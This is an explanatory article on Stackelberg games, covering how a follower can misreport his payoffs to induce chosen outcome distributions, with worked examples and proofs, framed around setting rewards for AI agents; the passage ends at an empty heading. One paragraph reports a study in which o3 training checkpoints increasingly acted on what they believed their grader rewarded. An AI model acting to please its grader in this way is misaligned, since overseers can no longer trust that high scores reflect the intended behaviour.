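# Setting an AI agent's reward to produce a chosen distribution of outcomes

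## The question and the game behind it

In reinforcement learning, an overseer writes a reward function that assigns a number to whatever an AI agent does, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. An overseer who can write any reward function therefore has a great deal of influence over the agent's behaviour. Overseers often want the same result every time, but sometimes they want a particular spread of results. For example, an overseer might want a tutoring program to mostly give hints and occasionally give the full answer. Game theory partly answers the questions of which spreads an overseer can get by choosing the reward function and how complicated a spread is worth asking for.

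Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give an example in which a language model initially answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral reply 10% of the time. The user values the neutral reply at 2 and the left-leaning one at 1. If the designer uses those values as the rewards, the split moves only to about 77% left-leaning and 23% neutral, because the method also penalises departures from the model's starting behaviour. Rewards of 3 for neutral and 0 for left-leaning move it to 31% left-leaning and 69% neutral. Exaggerating the user's values in the reward therefore serves the user better, since the model gives the preferred reply more often.

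### A leader, a follower and a commitment

Wang and colleagues analyse their case as a Stackelberg game, a two-player game in which the leader commits to a strategy and the follower sees it before choosing a response. (By convention the leader is "she" and the follower "he".) The game is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who argued in 1934 that a firm gains by committing to a production quantity before its rival does.

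The standard small example comes from Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), whose paper began the study of how to compute the best commitment. The leader picks a row, U or D, and the follower picks a column, L or R. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Suppose first that both players choose at the same time. U gives the leader 1 more than D in either column, so she plays U. The follower can work this out, so he plays L, which gives him 1 against U instead of the 0 he would get from R. Play ends at (U, L) and the leader gets 2.

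If the leader commits to D before the follower moves, he prefers R and she gets 3. Merely announcing D would not achieve this, because she would still gain 1 by switching to U whatever he did, and a follower who knows that plays L. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, makes this point about the same game with each of the leader's payoffs lowered by one.

The leader does better still with a mixed commitment, in which she fixes the probabilities of her actions and the follower learns those probabilities but not which action she will draw. A security patrol is in roughly this position if an intruder can study its habits for months but cannot tell which route it will take tonight. Let *p* be the probability that the leader plays U. The follower expects *p* from L and 1 − *p* from R, so R is at least as good for him when *p* is at most 1/2. While he plays R, the leader expects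 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + *p*. This increases with *p*, so she sets *p* to 1/2 and expects 3.5. Above 1/2, he switches to L and her expected payoff falls to 1 + *p*, which is at most 2.

The follower must not see how the coin lands before he moves. If he did, he would answer U with L and D with R, and the leader would average 2.5, which is less than she gets by committing to D outright.

A best response is a follower action that maximises his expected payoff given the leader's commitment. At the even mix, L and R are both best responses because each gives him 1/2, and the leader gets 3.5 only if he chooses R. The usual convention is that an indifferent follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the leader's best commitment under that convention and the follower's response to it. In the notation of *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg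 Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020), *x* is a mixed strategy of the leader, *j* is an action of the follower, *u*ᴸ(*x*, *j*) is the leader's expected payoff, and BR(*x*) is the set of the follower's best responses to *x*. The pair (*x*, *j*) is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium if *j* is in BR(*x*) and no other pair (*y*, *k*), with *k* in BR(*y*), gives the leader a higher *u*ᴸ.

The convention gives the leader only slightly more than she could get without it. If she puts 0.49 on U, the follower strictly prefers R and she still gets 3.49. But at exactly one half, a follower who picked L would leave her with 1.5. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) studies what leaders should do when followers' responses can be slightly suboptimal.

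An outcome is a possible end result of the game, here one of the four cells. An outcome distribution gives the probability of each outcome. The equilibrium just described gives (U, R) and (D, R) probability 1/2 each and the other two cells probability 0. The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with positive probability, so the support here contains two outcomes.

### Payoffs, rewards and payments

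"Payoff" has a narrower meaning in this theory than in ordinary speech, and people discussing AI incentives often confuse it with two other things.

A payoff is a player's evaluation of an outcome. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry explains that the consequence of a game might be money, winning or a feeling of guilt, and that the theory is concerned only with how the player values it. The follower's payoff of 1 at (D, R) means that he prefers that outcome to one with a payoff of 0, for whatever reason.

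In reinforcement learning, a reward is a signal that the training algorithm uses to change the agent. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that it is a mistake to treat this signal as the agent's payoff function. If a trainer rewards an agent each time it puts trash in a can, the reward strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, and the resulting agent may well pursue tidy rooms and have no interest in the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that complicates this view. Across successive checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training, the model's behaviour came to depend more on what it believed its grader rewarded. A theorem about payoffs still applies to rewards only to the extent that the trained agent acts as if its reward were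 its payoff, and experiments are needed to test whether it does.

A payment is a transfer, so it leaves the payer worse off by the amount paid. Contract theory studies payments from a principal to an agent whose effort she cannot observe and whom she pays according to results. Her utility is the value of the result minus the payment, and his is the payment minus the cost of his effort. (In contract theory, "reward" usually means the value of the result to the principal.) *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example with three possible results, worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal. The agent's most demanding action costs him 2 and yields the 7 with probability 5/6 and the 1 otherwise, for an average value of 6. The principal's best contract pays him 3 whenever the 7 appears. He is then indifferent between the most demanding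 action and a less demanding one, and breaks the tie in her favour. She pays 2.5 on average and keeps 3.5. If she could get the same behaviour by writing a 3 into a reward function, she would keep all 6, minus the cost of training.

The U/D game also shows the difference. In *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) let the leader commit to a strategy and also promise the follower some of her own utility if a certain outcome occurs. To bring about (U, R) for certain, she would have to transfer 1 to him, the amount he loses by playing R instead of L. That would leave her with 3, less than the 3.5 she gets from the even mix without a transfer. If she could instead rewrite his payoffs without giving up any utility, she would make R always his best choice, commit to U and keep the full 4.

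Proposals to pay AI agents for performance make the distinction harder to keep clear. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) models an agent as maximising the user's payment minus the cost of carrying out the task. This assumption rests partly on treating AI agents and the companies that provide them as one. The model may work well for pricing a service, but it does not describe an overseer who edits a reward function, because the edit transfers no money or utility.

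### The theorem and who does what in it

The central result comes from *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (Chen, Deng and Li, 2022). In the game, players take turns moving along a tree whose end points are the outcomes. Before play, the follower reports a payoff function, which may be false. The leader treats the report as true and makes her best commitment against it, and the follower then responds according to the reported payoffs. An outcome distribution is inducible if some reported payoff function makes it the result of a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Chen and colleagues gave exact conditions on the leader's payoffs for a distribution to be inducible. They also proved that there is always an inducible distribution with at most two outcomes in its support that is best for the follower's true payoff.

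So the follower is also the payoff-setter, meaning whoever chooses the payoff function the follower acts on. As a practical case, Chen and colleagues have in mind an online shop that learns from its customers' purchases how much each will pay, and customers who notice this and change their behaviour to get better prices. The shop is the leader because it posts prices first. The customers are the followers, and they construct the payoffs that the shop believes it is facing.

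In the U/D game, the outcome depends on whether the leader or the follower constructs the follower's payoffs. A leader who constructs them makes R always best for him and collects 4 at (U, R), as above. A follower who constructs them wants to raise his true payoff from the 1/2 he gets at the even mix to 1. He can do this by reporting that L is worth 1 to him against either row, while R is worth 0 against U and 1 against D. Any weight on U then makes L his strict best response, and the leader gets at most 2. If she commits to D, he is indifferent on the reported payoffs and breaks the tie in her favour by playing R, which gives her 3. She therefore commits to D, and his true payoff rises to 1 while hers falls from 3.5 to 3.

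Applying the theorem to AI training first requires settling who plays which role, because work on AI usually assigns the roles differently. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats the reward function as the designer's commitment and the agent's optimal policy as the follower's best response. Wang and colleagues likewise make the provider of the reward model the leader. In both, whoever writes the reward moves first and has no further move. In Chen and colleagues' setting, the leader has her own actions and fixed payoffs, and she chooses after the follower's payoff function is set.

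The payoff-setter cannot bring about every achievable distribution, because the leader is free to choose what she plays. The players can reach the cell (D, L), which gives her 1, but no payoff function for the follower will make it an equilibrium, because she can commit to U and get at least 2 whatever he does. For her to play her part in a one-shot game like this one, she must expect at least her maximin value, which is the most she can guarantee herself against any behaviour by the follower.

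An overseer with a target distribution must therefore determine whether it can be induced, given who sets the payoffs and what the other player can secure without cooperating, and whether two outcomes suffice. The second question needs care even where the theorem applies directly. Chen and colleagues proved that two outcomes are enough for a follower who wants the highest expected payoff, but an overseer may want a three-way spread for its own sake.

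## Which outcomes can be induced in a one-shot game

In a one-shot game, the leader commits once, the follower responds once and play ends. Birmpas and colleagues showed that the leader's maximin value is the only limit on the outcomes a follower can induce by setting his own payoffs. Chen and colleagues later studied the same question for game trees.

Here too, the follower can pass off false payoffs as his own, and the leader commits against them. She learns them by trying out commitments and watching how he responds, or by observing his payoffs as they play. He knows hers from the start. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) gave this tactic its name. (Which party in AI training corresponds to this follower is a separate question.)

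Two simplifications make the problem tractable. In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) treated the whole learning phase as a single report of payoffs by the follower, because they expected learning to be short compared with the play that follows. They also assumed that the follower keeps acting on the reported payoffs once the leader has committed to a strategy, even if another response would then be better for the follower. Birmpas and colleagues make the same assumptions. Their result doesn't depend on which algorithm the leader uses to learn.

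A profile (*x*, *j*) consists of the leader's commitment *x* and the follower's response *j*. It determines the outcome distribution, since the outcome is always in column *j* and falls in each row with the probability that *x* gives to that row. A profile is inducible if some payoffs for the follower make it an equilibrium. The follower cannot raise his payoff by randomising, because at least one of the responses he mixed would do as well for him alone.

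Some papers use "inducible" differently. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) calls an equilibrium inducible if the leader can secure the favourable tie-break herself, by committing to strategies that are very close to her equilibrium strategy and leave the follower with a single best response. That definition takes the payoffs as fixed, whereas inducibility here is about choosing them.

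### The leader's floor

Let *t* stand for *u*ᴸ(*x*, *j*), the leader's expected payoff at the target profile. Her maximin value is

*M* = max over *y* of min over *r* of *u*ᴸ(*y*, *r*),

where *y* ranges over her mixed strategies and *r* over his responses. Birmpas and colleagues proved that (*x*, *j*) is inducible if and only if *t* ≥ *M*.

The "only if" direction holds because the leader can guarantee herself at least *M* by committing to a maximin strategy, whatever the follower does. If *t* were below *M*, *x* would therefore not be her best commitment.

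For the other half, suppose *t* is at least *M*. The follower could respond to *x* with *j* and to every other commitment with the action that gives the leader the lowest payoff. Any other commitment would then give the leader at most *M*, so she could do no better than *x*.

This threat works if the follower can respond however he likes. A payoff-setter has less freedom, because he chooses only the number in each cell, and those numbers determine the responses. Expected payoffs are linear in the leader's probabilities, so the commitments to which a given response is best form a convex region with flat sides. Together, these regions cover all her possible commitments. A threat that makes an exception for the single point *x* usually breaks this pattern, and a leader who noticed could tell that the responses were fake.

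Birmpas and colleagues therefore weaken the threat. The follower plays *j* against every commitment at which *j* pays the leader at most *t*, since she has no reason to prefer those commitments to *x*. Against any other commitment, he plays whichever response other than *j* pays her least. The regions now have flat sides, and the weaker threat still deters her. It could fail only if, at some commitment, every response paid her more than *t*. But that commitment would guarantee her more than *t*, so *M* would be greater than *t*.

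### From a threat to a payoff function

Sometimes no payoff matrix can produce even the softened threat. Birmpas and colleagues show this with a game in which the leader has the following payoffs:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **top** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **middle** | 1 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| **bottom** | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

Let *p* be the probability she puts on the top row. She gets 1 − *p* against response 1 and an average of *p* against responses 2 and 3, so she cannot guarantee more than 1/2. She can guarantee 1/2 by putting probability 1/2 on top and 1/4 on each of the other rows, so *M* is 1/2. The target is an even mix of top and middle with response 1, which also gives her 1/2.

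Under the softened threat, the follower plays 1 whenever *p* is at least 1/2. When *p* is lower, he plays 2 if middle has more weight than bottom, and 3 if bottom has more weight than middle. The commitments with *p* equal to 1/2 form a line from the even mix of top and middle to the even mix of top and bottom. On the half of the line where middle is heavier, responses 1 and 2 must tie for best, because he switches from one to the other there. The difference between his payoffs from 1 and 2 is linear along the line, so it must also be zero on the other half. Response 2 would then tie for best where bottom is heavier, but under the threat it must be strictly worse there.

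So no payoff matrix reproduces the threat exactly. The theorem survives because the payoff-setter only needs to make the target an equilibrium, and a different pattern of responses can do that. Birmpas and colleagues construct suitable payoffs as follows. They choose a set *S* of responses other than *j* to serve as threats, and let *k* be the threat that pays the leader least at *x*. They also choose a positive constant α. The follower's constructed payoff *v* from each response, against any commitment *y*, is then:

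- *v*(*y*, *r*) = −*u*ᴸ(*y*, *r*) for each threat *r* in *S*;
- *v*(*y*, *j*) = −*u*ᴸ(*y*, *k*) + α(*t* − *u*ᴸ(*y*, *j*)) for the target response;
- *v*(*y*, *r*) = −*u*ᴸ(*y*, *k*) − 1 for every remaining response.

At the target commitment *x*, the bracketed term in the formula for *j* is zero, so the follower's payoff from *j* is −*u*ᴸ(*x*, *k*). This equals his payoff from the best threat, so *j* is a best response. He never uses the remaining responses, because *k* is always better for him by 1. If he chooses *j* against some other commitment *y*, then *j* must be at least as good for him as *k*, so the bracketed term is zero or positive and the leader gets at most *t*. If he chooses a threat, he chooses the one that gives her the least, because his payoffs from the threats are the negatives of hers.

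The target is therefore an equilibrium if, at every commitment where he uses a threat, the threat with the lowest payoff for her gives her at most *t*. Whether this holds depends on *S* and α.

It holds easily if *t* is at least what the leader could guarantee herself in a game without response *j*. The payoff-setter can then use all the other responses as threats and set α to 1, because at every commitment at least one of them gives her *t* or less. It also holds trivially if *j* never gives her more than *t*. In that case, the payoff-setter gives *j* a payoff of 1 everywhere and the other responses 0.

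The 3 × 3 game is an example of the hard case. Without response 1, the leader could guarantee herself 1, twice the target value, by playing top. The follower can deter her from playing top only with response 1, which gives her 0 there. He must therefore find response 1 attractive at commitments where both threats would be good for her, but not where response 1 would give her more than 1/2.

The construction fails in this game when α = 1. The leader could put 3/4 on top and 1/4 on bottom, which would make the follower indifferent between 1 and 3. He would break the tie in her favour by playing 3, and she would get 5/8.

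Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, shows that some value of α works. For any vector *b* and any finite list of vectors, exactly one of two statements is true. Either *b* is a sum of non-negative multiples of the vectors on the list, or some direction makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with every vector on the list and more than 90 degrees with *b*.

To apply the lemma, Birmpas and colleagues consider the commitments where *j* pays the leader at least *t*, and choose the one, *y*\*, that maximizes her lowest payoff from the other responses. The candidate threats are the responses that give her this lowest payoff at *y*\*. In the lemma, *b* is the direction in which her payoff from *j* falls fastest. The list consists of the directions in which her payoffs from the candidate threats rise fastest, together with a vector for each row that has zero probability at *y*\*,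 or more generally for each boundary that *y*\* touches. They show that no small change from *y*\* can raise her payoff from *j* without lowering her payoff from at least one candidate threat, which rules out the lemma's second statement.

The first statement must therefore be true, and its multiples are the numbers the payoff-setter needs. He keeps the responses with positive multiples as threats and sets α to 1 divided by the multiple for *k*. Then, if a commitment would give the leader more than *t* under every threat, *j* is strictly better for the follower than any threat, so the follower plays *j* and the leader gets at most *t*.

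In the 3 × 3 game, *y*\* is the commitment with 1/2 on top and 1/4 on each of the other rows. What response 1 pays the leader falls by exactly the average of the rises in what responses 2 and 3 pay her. Both multiples are therefore 1/2, and α is 2. The constructed payoffs for the follower are:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **top** | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| **middle** | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| **bottom** | −3/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |

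If the leader commits to playing top and middle with equal probability, the follower gets −1/4 from response 1, −1/4 from response 2 and −3/4 from response 3. He breaks the tie in her favour, which gives her 1/2, the most she can get from any commitment. If she instead commits to playing top with probability 3/4 and bottom with probability 1/4, response 1 is strictly best for him and she gets only 1/4.

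### The follower's best target

Once the payoff-setter knows which profiles are inducible, choosing among them is straightforward. Let *u*ᶠ(*x*, *j*) be the follower's true expected payoff. For each response *j*, he solves

maximise *u*ᶠ(*x*, *j*) over the leader's mixed strategies *x*, subject to *u*ᴸ(*x*, *j*) ≥ *M*,

and then takes the response with the highest value. Both expressions are linear in *x*, so each of these problems is a linear programme, which computers solve quickly even for large games. The constructed payoffs also take only polynomial time to compute.

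In the next game, the leader chooses among a, b and c, and the follower chooses between 1 and 2. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's true payoff second.

| | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 10 | 2, 0 |
| **c** | 1, 3 | 2, 0 |

The leader gets 2 whenever the follower plays response 2, so she cannot guarantee herself more than 2. Playing a guarantees her at least 2, so *M* is 2. If the follower acts on his true payoffs, response 1 is never worse for him than response 2. When she commits to a, he is indifferent and breaks the tie in her favour by playing 1. She then gets 4 and he gets 0.

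For response 1, the programme maximises 10*p*_b + 3*p*_c subject to 4*p*_a + *p*_c ≥ 2, where *p*_a, *p*_b and *p*_c are the weights on the rows. The constraint requires *p*_a to be at least (2 − *p*_c)/4, which leaves at most 1/2 − (3/4)*p*_c for b. His payoff is then at most 5 − 4.5*p*_c, so any weight on c makes him worse off. The solution is an even mix of a and b, worth 5 to him and 2 to the leader. For response 2 he gets 0 whatever she plays, so 5 is the best he can induce. (The solution uses only two rows because the programme has a single constraint apart from the requirement that the weights form a probability distribution.)

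Response 2 alone guarantees the leader no more than 2, so this is one of the easy cases, and the construction with α equal to 1 works. It gives the follower payoffs of −4, 0 and −1 in column 1 and −2 throughout column 2. He prefers response 1 when 4*p*_a + *p*_c is below 2, which is exactly when response 1 gives her less than 2. When that sum is above 2, he prefers response 2, which gives her 2. So the most she can get is 2, which the even mix of a and b with response 1 gives her.

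The constructed payoffs here are the leader's payoffs with the sign reversed, so she believes she is playing a zero-sum game. Gan and colleagues found that this is the normal result in security games, in which a defender spreads her guards over several targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. In one of their examples, the defender has one guard for targets A and B and loses 1 if an attack succeeds. The attacker values a successful attack on A at 3 and on B at 1. If he is truthful, she guards A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, and he expects 3/4. If he acts as if A were also worth only 1 to him, she guards each with probability 1/2. He then attacks A and expects 3/2, and her expected loss rises from 1/4 to 1/2. She ends up playing her maximin strategy, which she could have computed without learning anything about him.

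In games where the players' interests partly agree, the leader can keep more than her maximin value, which is 2 in the U/D game. For response R, the programme maximises the follower's payoff, 1 − *p*, subject to the leader's payoff, 3 + *p*, being at least 2, which always holds. He does best when she plays D, which gives him 1 and her 3. For response L, his best payoff is also 1, at (U, L), where she gets 2. So the false report that raised his payoff from 1/2 to 1 was the best available to him, and it left her with 1 more than her maximin value.

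By misreporting his payoffs, the follower can greatly raise his own payoff and lower the leader's. Birmpas and colleagues give a game in which the leader gets 1 if she plays the first row and the follower plays the first column, and 0 otherwise. The first column gives him 0 against the first row and 1 against the second, and the second column always gives him α, between 0 and 1. If he reports truthfully, she plays the first row with probability 1 − α, which is just low enough to keep him in the first column, and he gets α. If he pretends that the second column gives him β instead, she plays the first row with probability 1 − β and he gets β. With α at 0.01 and β at 0.99, his payoff rises from 0.01 to 0.99 and hers falls from 0.99 to 0.01.

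### Making the result unique

An inducible profile is an equilibrium of the constructed game, but that game may have other equilibria. In the a/b/c game with the zero-sum payoffs, the leader gets 2 from a large set of commitments and has no reason to prefer the one the follower wants. She could commit to a, in which case he would play action 2 and his true payoff would be 0. She could also put 1/3 on a and 2/3 on c, in which case he might play action 1 and his true payoff would be 2. All of these are strong Stackelberg equilibria of the constructed game. The convention that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour doesn't help him, because the leader is the one who is indifferent here.

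Birmpas and colleagues call a profile strongly inducible if some payoff matrix for the follower makes it the only strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In the a/b/c game, the follower can strongly induce a profile very close to his best one by making two changes.

He first aims for slightly more weight on a. The new target puts 1/2 + ε on a and 1/2 − ε on b, for a small ε > 0, and pays the leader 2 + 4ε. He raises all his constructed payoffs in column 1 by 4ε, which makes the new target an equilibrium. She no longer has a reason to choose a commitment that he answers with response 2, since that still pays her only 2. But she can also get 2 + 4ε from some mix of a and c, or of all three rows, with response 1. So he subtracts 1 from his constructed payoff at (c, 1). His constructed payoffs in column 1 are now −4 + 4ε for a, 4ε for b and −2 + 4ε for c, and those in column 2 are all still −2.

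He now accepts response 1 only if 4*p*_a + 2*p*_c is at most 2 + 4ε. The leader's payoff from response 1 is 4*p*_a + *p*_c, so it is at most 2 + 4ε − *p*_c. She gets 2 + 4ε only if she puts no weight on c and exactly 1/2 + ε on a, so the target is the unique equilibrium. His true payoff there is 5 − 10ε, so making the equilibrium unique lowers his payoff by 10ε. With ε at 0.01, he gets 4.9 and she gets 2.04. At the target, he is still exactly indifferent between his two responses, which becomes a problem if he responds only approximately optimally.

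Birmpas and colleagues call the leader's payoff matrix max-degenerate if, for some response of the follower, more than one row gives the leader her highest payoff. If the matrix is not max-degenerate, then for any ε greater than 0 the follower can strongly induce a profile whose true value to him is within ε of that of the best inducible profile.

The proof starts from the follower's best inducible profile and, among the commitments that lower his payoff by at most ε, takes one that maximizes the leader's payoff. If she gains anything, it adds a penalty on the unused rows and raises α until the chosen profile is the only equilibrium. If she gains nothing, response *j* already gave her the highest payoff it can, so the follower makes *j* his best response to everything. Uniqueness then depends on her having only one best row against *j*, and this step requires the condition.

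The a/b/c game is max-degenerate, since the leader's payoff in column 2 is 2 in every row. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover it, but the two changes work anyway because the leader gains from the new target. The guarantee's condition is sufficient but not necessary for near-optimal strong inducibility.

Birmpas and colleagues also show how badly things can go without it:

| | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
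| **top** | 1/4, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
| **middle** | 0, 1/2 | 1/3, 0 |
| **bottom** | 1/4, 1 | 2/3, 0 |

The follower's best outcome is (bottom, 1), which gives him 1 and the leader 1/4. Her maximin value is also 1/4, so he can induce this outcome by making response 1 strictly better than response 2 whatever she plays. But top then gives her 1/4 as well, and if she plays it he gets only 1/2. He can't break her tie by threatening to play 2, because response 2 gives her at least 1/3 whatever she does. If he made response 2 a best response to even one commitment, she would choose a commitment that he answers with 2, and he would get 0. No profile with response 1 is strongly inducible, so his best strongly inducible payoff is 0, compared with 1 if he could rely on her to choose the equilibrium he prefers.

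If someone drew the leader's payoffs uniformly at random, ties of this kind would occur with probability zero. They are much more likely in games people write by hand with a few round numbers, such as the a/b/c game.

The small loss ε is sometimes unavoidable even without ties. In another of Birmpas and colleagues' games, the leader's three rows pay her 1, 0 and 1/2 in column 1 and 0, 1 and 1/4 in column 2, and her maximin value is 1/2. The follower's best outcome is the third row with response 1, which pays him 1 and her 1/2. But she could instead play an even mix of the first two rows. If response 1 is a best response to that mix, she also gets 1/2, so the equilibrium isn't unique. If response 2 is the only best response, she can shift slightly more weight to the second row and get more than 1/2, so the intended outcome isn't an equilibrium. The follower can instead aim for a mix with a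 small weight *q* on the first row and the rest on the third, with response 1. This raises her payoff to 1/2 + *q*/2 and lowers his to 1 − 3*q*/4, and suitable payoffs make it the unique equilibrium.

### Leaders who suspect and followers who must learn

These results assume that the leader believes the follower's apparent payoffs. If she suspects manipulation, she can commit in advance to a policy that specifies what she will play for each set of payoffs he might appear to have. In the security example, Gan and colleagues point out that she could guard B with probability 0.49 whenever the apparent payoffs would otherwise lead her to split evenly. An attacker who keeps pretending must then attack B, which gives him about 1/2, less than the 3/4 he gets by being truthful.

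The leader in the a/b/c game could do the same without lowering her own payoff. Under the zero-sum payoffs, she could put 0.51 on a instead of 0.5. He would have to play 2, his true payoff would be 0, and she would still get 2. Under the payoffs that make the target unique, punishing him this way would lower her payoff by 4ε, so those payoffs give her a small incentive not to deviate, as well as settling which equilibrium she chooses.

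Gan and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best policy in security games, using a worst-case measure of how good a policy is. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) notes that the problem is NP-hard for general games, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. The paper also drops the assumption that the follower knows the leader's payoffs at the start. He can learn his best manipulation by reporting different payoff functions and checking which profiles they induce, and the number of reports he needs grows only polynomially with the size of the game's description. This requires the leader to respond optimally to each new report without realising that they all come from the same person, which is plausible for an online platform where one customer can open many accounts. The follower must also be able to ask whether a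 particular profile is an equilibrium, so the method doesn't cover cases where he sees only the equilibrium the leader chooses.

A follower can also manipulate a leader who doesn't try to learn his payoffs. Yu and Chen (2024), in *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, consider a leader who repeatedly picks a single action, sees what she earns and gradually favours the actions that have paid best. In their example, her first action pays her 0.3 or 0.1 and her second pays her 0.2 or 0.3, depending on his response. If he always gives his true best response, she settles on her first action and he gets 0.1 per round. If he instead answers each action with the response that pays her least, she earns 0.1 from the first and 0.2 from the second, so she settles on the second and he gets 1 per round. Her 0.2 is the most she can guarantee herself with a single action.

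A leader who is learning about a follower can sometimes benefit from his manipulation. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) studies a repeated game in which the leader estimates the follower's private parameter from his past behaviour. In one example, her estimation method is biased, and his manipulation reduces her losses by partly cancelling the bias.

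## Game trees and the two-outcome theorem

In a one-shot game, the follower acts before he can see the result of the leader's randomisation. In the game trees that Chen and colleagues studied, the players take turns and each sees what the other has done so far. When the leader can randomise in such a game, her maximin value alone no longer determines which outcome distributions the follower can induce.

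Their games are played by a leader and a follower on a finite tree. Each decision node belongs to one of the two players, who chooses among the options there. Every path ends at a leaf, and the leaves are the outcomes. Whoever is to move knows all the earlier moves, and there are no chance moves such as dice rolls. As before, the follower is the payoff-setter. The leader now commits to what she will do at each of her nodes.

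In one example game, the leader first stops or continues. If she continues, the follower quits or stays. If he stays, the leader chooses High, Middle or Low, which are named for the size of her payoff.

| Outcome | How play gets there | Leader's payoff | Follower's true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | leader stops | 3 | 1 |
| **Quit** | leader continues, follower quits | 2 | 0 |
| **High** | leader continues, follower stays, leader picks High | 6 | 0 |
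| **Middle** | leader continues, follower stays, leader picks Middle | 3 | 1 |
| **Low** | leader continues, follower stays, leader picks Low | 0 | 6 |

If the follower reports his true payoffs, the leader commits to continuing and then picking High. Quitting and staying are both worth 0 to him, so he breaks the tie in her favour and stays. She gets 6 and he gets 0.

An outcome distribution is realisable if some pair of strategies produces it. The leader may randomise at any of her nodes. As in one-shot games, the follower gains nothing by randomising, and Chen and colleagues assume that he never does. A distribution is therefore realisable exactly when the follower takes one option for certain at every one of his nodes that play reaches with positive probability. In the example, the leader can split play between High and Low, or between Stop and High. No pair of strategies splits it between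 Quit and High, because the follower would have to randomise between quitting and staying.

### When the leader cannot randomise

Suppose first that the leader must commit to a single option at each of her nodes, so that play always ends at a single outcome. We find her maximin value by working up from the bottom of the tree, taking the highest value at her nodes and the lowest at the follower's. She can get 6 at her last node, but the follower can hold her to 2 by quitting, so continuing guarantees her only 2. Stopping guarantees her 3, so her maximin value at the root, where play begins, is 3.

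Chen and colleagues proved that the follower can induce an outcome in this setting if and only if it gives the leader at least her maximin value at the root. In the example, the follower can induce Stop, Middle and High but not Quit or Low. The most he can get is 1, from Stop or Middle.

The condition is necessary for the same reason as in one-shot games. To show that it is sufficient, Chen and colleagues build the follower's payoffs by working through the tree. In branches the leader could choose but shouldn't, the follower reports the negatives of her payoffs, so she can get no more than that branch's maximin value. At his own nodes, he threatens to take the alternative with the lowest maximin value. He reports that the target is slightly better for him than this threat and that everything else is worse. If the option leading to the target already has the lowest maximin value, he makes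 all the alternatives unattractive and continues the construction one level down.

To induce Middle, for example, he could report payoffs of 2 for Middle, 1 for Quit and 0 for High and Low. His payoff for Stop doesn't matter, because he has no move before it. If the leader commits to High, he quits and she gets 2. If she commits to Middle, he stays and she gets 3, the same as she gets by stopping.

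The follower has more control over where play ends by setting the payoffs than the leader has by committing to a strategy. The leader can steer play to an outcome only if it gives the follower at least his maximin value at each of his nodes along the way. The follower only has to make sure the outcome gives the leader at least her maximin value at the root.

### What changes when she can

Randomising can help the leader in a tree, as it does in a one-shot game. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, it raises her payoff from 2 to 2.8. It can also defeat reports that would have worked against a leader who doesn't randomise. Against the report just described, she could commit to an even mix of High and Middle. Staying would then be worth 1 to the follower, the same as quitting, so he would stay and she would average 4.5.

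The follower can fix this report by giving Middle and Quit the same payoff and making High and Low worse than both. Any weight on High or Low then makes him quit. But for some distributions that give the leader more than her maximin value, no change to the report works.

One of them is an even split between Stop and High, which gives the leader 4.5 on average, well above 3. It can occur only if the follower stays when the leader continues and commits to High. But the leader would then get 6 every time she continues and only 3 when she stops, so she would never stop. No payoff function for the follower can change this. Chen and colleagues give a similar example with a maximin value of 4, in which the leader always does better by putting all her weight on one branch.

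The one-shot game differs because the follower moves without seeing the leader's action. He responds to her probabilities as a whole, so he can threaten to respond differently if she plays one action too often. In a game tree, he sees whether she stopped or continued before he moves. His best response after she continues depends only on what she will do from then on, so he cannot punish her for continuing too often.

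The follower can sometimes give the leader a reason to mix at a later node by threatening to quit before she gets there. Whether the threat works depends on what she would get if he quit. Suppose the follower moves first, and the leader gets 6 if he quits. If he stays, she either takes 2 or hands the move back to him, and he then chooses between an outcome that gives her 8 and one that gives her 0. Her maximin value is 2, because he can stay and choose the 0 if she hands the move back. The target is an even mix of the outcomes that give her 2 and 8, for an average of 5.

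The target requires the follower to choose the 8 whenever the leader hands the move back. She can therefore commit to always handing it back. If he stays, she gets 8, and if he quits, she gets 6, so she gets more than the intended 5 either way. Chen and colleagues' second counterexample works on the same principle. The leader can get 8 there, while the target would give her 5.

These examples also show why the linear programme for one-shot games doesn't work for game trees. In the Stop/Quit game, Stop for certain and High for certain are both inducible, but an even mix of them isn't, so the inducible distributions don't form a convex set. Converting the tree into a payoff matrix doesn't help either, since the matrix can be exponentially larger than the tree.

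### Exact conditions

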